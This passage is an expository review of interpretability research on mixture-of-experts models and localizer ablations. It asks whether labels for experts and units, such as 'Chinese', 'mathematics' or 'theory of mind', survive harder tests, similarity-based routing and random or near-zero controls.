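*RouterInterp* repeats the naming method under harder conditions, where its average F1 is only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The original test had ten positive and ten negative passages, with the positive ones drawn from the expert's strongest activations. In the new test, only 15% of the passages are positive, and they come from the expert's ordinary traffic. The smaller share of positive passages lowers F1 considerably even when a name is equally good. Suppose a name lets the scorer recognise 80% of the positive passages and wrongly accept 20% of the negative ones.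 With ten of each, F1 is 0.80. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the scorer correctly accepts 12 and wrongly accepts 17, so F1 falls to 0.55.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of passages and from a stricter scorer. A name based on an expert's strongest activations may describe its most conspicuous job and miss the others. *RouterInterp*'s own descriptions, which list several jobs per expert, score 0.49 and 0.60. One expert responds both to instructions in the C programming language and to names of spices. Narrowing the label doesn't help with an expert like that, because each narrow label leaves out most of what the expert does.

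The third kind of evidence in *The Expert Strikes Back* comes closest to a causal test. For 30 experts in OLMoE, the researchers wrote sentences that should activate the expert and make it promote a certain word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the last "the" should activate the expert, which should then promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the word in its layer. But OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so an expert needs to do little more than run to be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases, compared with the 87.5% expected if routing were even. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the labels predict when an expert is active. The researchers didn't remove any experts, and they recommend treating their labels as tentative until somebody tests them by ablation.

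A label can also leave out the format of the text used to choose the neurons. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for open-ended Chinese text from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its score on a multiple-choice exam in Chinese fell from 84.4% to 76.8%. Removing the same number of neurons chosen using Chinese multiple-choice questions reduced it to 37.4%, while removing 10% at random left it at 82.8%. Both sets could be labelled "Chinese", but the second evidently includes much more of what is needed for this kind of exam. One could test whether those neurons support knowledge of Chinese or the ability to choose between lettered options by removing the neurons for medical multiple-choice questions and repeating the Chinese exam, but the researchers tested each set only on tasks that matched its label.

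### Routing by similarity

A more radical objection is that experts don't divide up the work by subject in the first place. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix. For two tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the difference between their router scores can't exceed

$$\lVert W_g x_i - W_g x_j \rVert \le \lVert W_g \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

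where $\lVert W_g \rVert$ is the most by which the router's matrix can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their scores must be close too, and the tokens will tend to go to the same experts. (The paper proves a tighter version that uses the directions in which the vectors vary most.) The reverse doesn't hold, because the router can ignore a difference between two vectors, so very different tokens can also share experts. Measurements on five models showed both patterns.

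Experts can still specialise. If the model gives Arabic tokens similar vectors, the router will tend to send them to the same experts, and those experts can become good at Arabic. But the tokens sent to an expert may not match any human category, because routing depends on which tokens have similar vectors at that layer.

In one experiment, they ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of those experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems written by the same model. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model shared considerably more. How a solution was written therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved, so a "geometry expert" found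 from one model's solutions might partly be an expert in that model's way of writing.

The kind of text also affected which experts looked dispensable. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when they included the answers to the prompts. In those layers, the model used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon while reading them, but different ones once it was writing an answer.

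They suspect this happens because gpt-oss begins every answer with the same formatting, so its last layers prepare the same next tokens whatever the prompt is about. A model without that kind of structured reasoning did not show a comparable effect. An ablation of gpt-oss scored only on questions could easily make an expert look useless even if the model needs it for the answers.

### Labels from localizers

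Localizers avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses a contrast that should isolate the skill. They can find units that matter, but the size of the effect depends on how many the researcher removes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the top 0.5% of units for grammar lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. The ratio of localized to random damage fell from more than five to about 1.2 because removing that many units does a lot of general harm.

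Jamaa and colleagues found no such advantage over random units for mathematics or for reasoning about other minds. On all three benchmarks for reasoning about other people's false beliefs, removing the units picked by the mathematics localizer did more damage than removing those picked by the localizer for other minds. If the labels were right, the opposite should have happened.

The labels may have failed because the contrasts were too narrow. The mathematics localizer compares addition and subtraction of numbers between 100 and 200 with the same operations on numbers between 1 and 20, while the benchmark includes algebra and geometry. The localizer could select units that help with carrying digits but contribute little to a proof about triangles. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of stimuli.

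Their most surprising result, that removing the "least active" units did the most damage in mathematics, may have a simpler explanation. They rank units by the t statistic and treat those with the lowest values as the least involved. But if the values keep their sign, as the formula implies, these units respond much more strongly to easy arithmetic than to hard, and could be very important for mathematics. A better control would use the units with values closest to zero, which don't distinguish the two conditions.

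Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used that control and a much larger set of stimuli. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 short stories and questions modelled on experiments that had worked in brain scans. Some contrast a person's false belief with an outdated photograph or timetable, as before, and others involve economic games, moral judgements or irony. They built eight localizers from these stimuli, used them to select units in 20 language models (at most 1% of the total), and set those units to zero.

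On average across all models and localizers, removing the selected units harmed reasoning about other minds more than removing the control units did. However, only three of the eight localizers showed this difference individually, one of them marginally. Those three used stories about false beliefs or economic games. The localizer based on irony and deceit did not show it, though it was designed to cover what people intend to communicate. Whether a model appears to have units for understanding other minds therefore depends on which stories the researcher uses to look for them.

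The control is also easier to beat than a random one, because units that barely respond to the contrast may do little in general. Removing the selected units did not credibly lower scores on two tests of general language ability, but the difference between that effect and the effect on understanding implied meanings was too uncertain to show that the units were specific to reasoning about other minds.

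In an additional analysis, removing the units found with the false-belief and game stories did about as much harm to entity tracking, which means remembering where objects are after a series of moves. A model following a story in which Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out has to track both the keys and Tom's belief about them. "Entity tracking" could therefore be at least as accurate a name for some of these units as "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about mental states.
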